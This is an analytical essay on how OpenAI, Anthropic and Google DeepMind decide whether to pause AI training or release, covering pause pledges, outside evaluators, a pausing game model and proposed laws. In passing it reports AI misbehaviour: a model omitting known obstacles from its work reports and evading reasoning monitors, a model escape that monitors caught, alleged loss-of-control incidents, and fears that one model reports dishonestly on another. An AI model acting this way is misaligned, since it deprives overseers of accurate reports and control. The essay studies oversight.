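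OpenAI offers much more evidence and is frank about its limits. *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so the company relies on test results and on observation in narrower settings. In one study, it found that models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that behaves well only when watched would be expected to do the opposite. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use. Such tests may therefore be more useful for ranking two models than for estimating how often either will misbehave, and a reviewer at a gate usually needs the estimate.

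The reviewers are mostly insiders. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In the November document, OpenAI writes only that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group, so it is unclear which decisions must be. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above the company, and is the closest of the three to an independent reviewer.

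Management has the power to refuse, and has used it to pause training and to withhold a finished model. The advisory group can't stop a model if management disagrees.

A model that fails a review stays at its present stage. When a safeguard breaks, OpenAI investigates even if no one was harmed. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the advisory group decides if people disagree. The company could also face an outside penalty. California's law, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to comply with its published framework. But OpenAI's framework for that purpose is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says includes internal practices beyond the legal requirements. A company can drop such a practice without breaking the law.

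### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once had a firmer rule that specified when it would stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories, and set protections for each. If the company could not provide the protections its models required, it would temporarily stop training more powerful ones. However, Anthropic still judged for itself whether a model had reached the next level.

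Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, the company wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead.

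Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old rule with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, regular Risk Reports, and outside review of those reports. It also separates what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry from what the company will do alone. One roadmap goal, set in February, was to build an automated system that could find ways round Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October, almost three months early. A dated goal is better than a general promise to be careful because outsiders can check whether it is met on time, but missing one doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything.

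Later versions gave a larger role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that is meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Anthropic reports that since April 2026 the trust can ask for outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. These powers can get the trust better evidence, but they don't let it veto a training run.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rule. He also grants that the earlier policy led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own. But he objects that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future promises from Anthropic or any other company less credible, which makes it harder for laboratories and governments to reach agreements. Holden Karnofsky, who argued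 for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers aspirational goals.

Both could be right. A company may have good reason to drop a bad rule and still lose trust by dropping it. But Anthropic could have made its argument about competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. What changed was that Anthropic had more to lose by keeping it, and a commitment to stop is only useful if the company keeps it in that situation.

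Nine months later Anthropic put off pretraining its next model anyway. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that small-scale research continued. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. So a developer may stop without having promised to. The delay holds up the next step, as a gate should, but it will end when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress, with no clear criterion and no outside reviewer.

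### Google DeepMind's rule

Google DeepMind bases its decisions on Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, these levels cover misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. A model that reaches one can go on general release only after a governance body inside the company finds its safety case adequate. The company extended this kind of review to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

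METR lists Google DeepMind among the developers with conditions for halting both deployment and development. However, the company says only that its response to a dangerous model "may" include putting work on hold. It has specified who conducts the review and what evidence they use, but its managers decide case by case whether to stop work.

### When gates have held

In February 2025 members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to come out, might help people make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were rushing to release their own models. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says he ordered more tests. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it slightly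 late. A delay of a few days doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the tests had gone badly.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case. OpenAI cancelled its release after poor results in internal tests. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the news, and OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back to meet its safety standards. The company gave up something of value, since it had paid for the training and planned to launch the model. Although the decision protected customers, it came after OpenAI's own systems had been exposed to the model.

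OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the company's report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, and says it applied its strongest safeguards so far. But reviewers depend on tests and monitors, and they approved a model that was harder to test and monitor than the one before. Whether stronger safeguards make up for that is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI was judging its own product.

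### When gates may have given way

Some of the best-known evidence on the other side comes from anonymous sources. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups had days to evaluate models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Eight sources are a lot, and automation could explain some of the time saved, but outsiders can't check either account without the dates and the test plans.

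Accusations from named people are easier to weigh. David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee, has criticised the company's haste under his own name. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that Bonta counts 80 incidents of "loss of control", including the attack on Hugging Face, and blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but a court can make OpenAI produce the documents needed to test them.

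Companies have revised their thresholds as their models got close to them. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI describes the new practices as stricter. In the 2025 version, the company had already reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly announced the change and didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

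A company that revises a threshold as it reaches it may be acting in good faith, since people often discover what a rule fails to measure only when they have to use it. Fermi's team also revised its estimate of the critical point after each reading, but it couldn't move the point itself, whereas a company can move its own threshold. The company could remove most of the suspicion by applying stricter rules immediately and looser ones only to models it hasn't begun to train.

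### The fear of pausing alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each developer, counting both its profits and its share of the harm from any disaster. A's number comes first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both would most like to pause together. But if A expects B to continue, A does better to continue as well, and gets 2 instead of 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. If A thinks that B will pause with probability *p*, then

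value of pausing = 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

value of continuing = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

A should pause if *p* is more than one half. If pausing alone were much worse, with a payoff of −2 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that B would pause. More competitors also make pausing harder to justify. If there are four others, each deciding independently and 80 per cent likely to pause, the chance that all four pause is only 41 per cent.

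In terms of this calculation, Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic is that withdrawing a credible promise to pause lowers everyone else's *p*, which the promise had raised. Anthropic's defence is that the outcome in the top right-hand corner of the table is bad for the world as well as for the company that pauses.

The game changes if a developer that continues while the other pauses would take the whole market, an outcome worth 5 points. Continuing is then better for A whatever B does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma, and A would continue even if it fully trusted B to pause. A penalty of 2 points for continuing would make pausing the better choice again. Companies in this game therefore need enforcement, whereas reassurance is enough in the first game.

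OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom notes OpenAI's complaint that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, reports that Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

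A company that pauses alone may lose less money than it fears. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay. This is only one morning's trading, and something else in his essay may have pleased investors. He also wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic to replace software it used to buy, and shares in several software companies fell that day.

### Outside evaluators and voluntary agreements

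AI companies could reassure each other if someone they all trusted could see inside each one. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give permanent outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators' work would include checking whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to. Altman agreed to do the same at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he didn't commit to any particular policy.

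OpenAI's November agreements fall short of this. Besides Apollo's work on covert misbehaviour, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest RL run, Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, although that was the main point of the proposal. Transluce may come closest in early 2027, when it hopes to learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

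The assessors also see less than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to staff. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed after he worked with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Four competent groups with partial access are better than none, but a competitor won't learn from them whether OpenAI has really stopped a run.

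The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI cites it as a reason for the assessments, so it has had some effect, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord could raise *p* in the table a little, but it imposes no penalty on a company that continues.

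Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, either. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could closely resemble such an agreement.

### Proposals for binding rules

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei asks for legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo outside tests and audits, let evaluators in, wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successor, and meet safety standards that rise with a model's capability. States could go further than the federal law, and a company that obeyed it would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. Regulators could block training as well as release, so a reviewer outside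 the company could stop the next step.

OpenAI made a rival proposal the same day. It wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they cross each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wants the limits to change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The proposal resembles a gate, and its first criterion is tied to the monitoring that reviewers need. But OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. GPT-6.2 Astra's progress at evading monitors also suggests that the first threshold may already be close.

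Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's principles but doubts that risk reports and audits will constrain companies. He can't see how to specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't game, and he notes that Anthropic itself wrote one framework for California's law but really uses a separate policy. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which bears directly on the fifth premise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this or why it would then act on it.

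Other critics think the proposals go too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that the regulator would be a single point of failure, because Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not for aligning the officials with power over it. This danger exists with any regulator, and legislators can reduce it with published criteria, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. Le Pogam also argues that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow would protect those laboratories from competition. That is a good reason to limit the rules to the most capable models, as Amodei does, although a new company that caught up would then face the full cost.

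The larger objection to slowing down is that somebody else won't. Amodei partly agrees. He rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large, but he thinks democracies have enough of a lead to take precautions. Mowshowitz believes the lead over China is larger than Amodei thinks. If they are wrong, an American slowdown would reduce the lead without making the world's most advanced models any safer. Each month of delay also harms people who would benefit from a new medicine, and safety reviews don't count that harm.

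Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its offices called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. A ban is stronger than a gate, and it has the practical advantage that nobody has to decide each time whether the evidence is good enough. But companies already use AI in their research to some extent, so a law would have to specify how much is allowed.

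### Reviewing research that AI does

Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, by the company's own count. This figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the decisions, because people may still choose the experiments and judge the results. Amodei says AI can't yet build its successor without human involvement, but may be able to in the near future. OpenAI also says fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

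The same companies are working towards more automation. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* names an automated AI researcher as a goal, along with ways for people to stay involved. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for self-improvement. OpenAI defined that level in 2025 as comparable to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

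Faster research puts pressure on review even if nobody wants to weaken it. Suppose developing a model takes 120 days of research and 30 days of review, so review is a fifth of the total. If AI makes the research four times faster, research takes 30 days and review becomes half the total. A manager who wants to save more time will then try to shorten review. The reviewers may also have more to examine, since a faster laboratory runs more experiments between gates.

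People can also be the slow part of an emergency response. After OpenAI's monitors caught the escape of 20 September, staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The company's Control Room now needs only 35 seconds to carry out a stop order, so most of a similar delay would come from deciding to give the order. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes three or four actions in 35 seconds and 900 in two and a half hours. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on a single mathematical problem, and that many agents acting at the same rate would take nine million actions in two and a half hours.

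Developers already use AI to review AI. Automated monitors read far more than people could, and at OpenAI they can stop some work without waiting for a person. But a model that checks a closely related model may share its blind spots or report on it dishonestly, as the investigators of the July attack feared when they had to rely on Sol. OpenAI warns that as AI does more of the research, people may struggle to monitor or direct it and could lose practical control. An automated reviewer is safest when it can stop work by itself but needs a person's consent to let it continue.

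Amodei proposes that Congress require a wait of 60 to 90 days between finishing a much more capable model and using it to improve the next one. The wait is meant to slow the process so that people stay involved, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research. If each model had to wait before helping with its successor, there could be at most 26 successive models a year under the 14-day rule, six under a 60-day rule and four under a 90-day rule.

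The rule limits how often a developer can take a step, but not how large each step is. Two weeks may also be too short for rare misbehaviour to appear, especially if few people use the model. The wait helps only if the people studying the model can extend it when they find something wrong. In Anthropic's trial, Anthropic makes that decision, and it plans to publish a policy on the pace of its development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).
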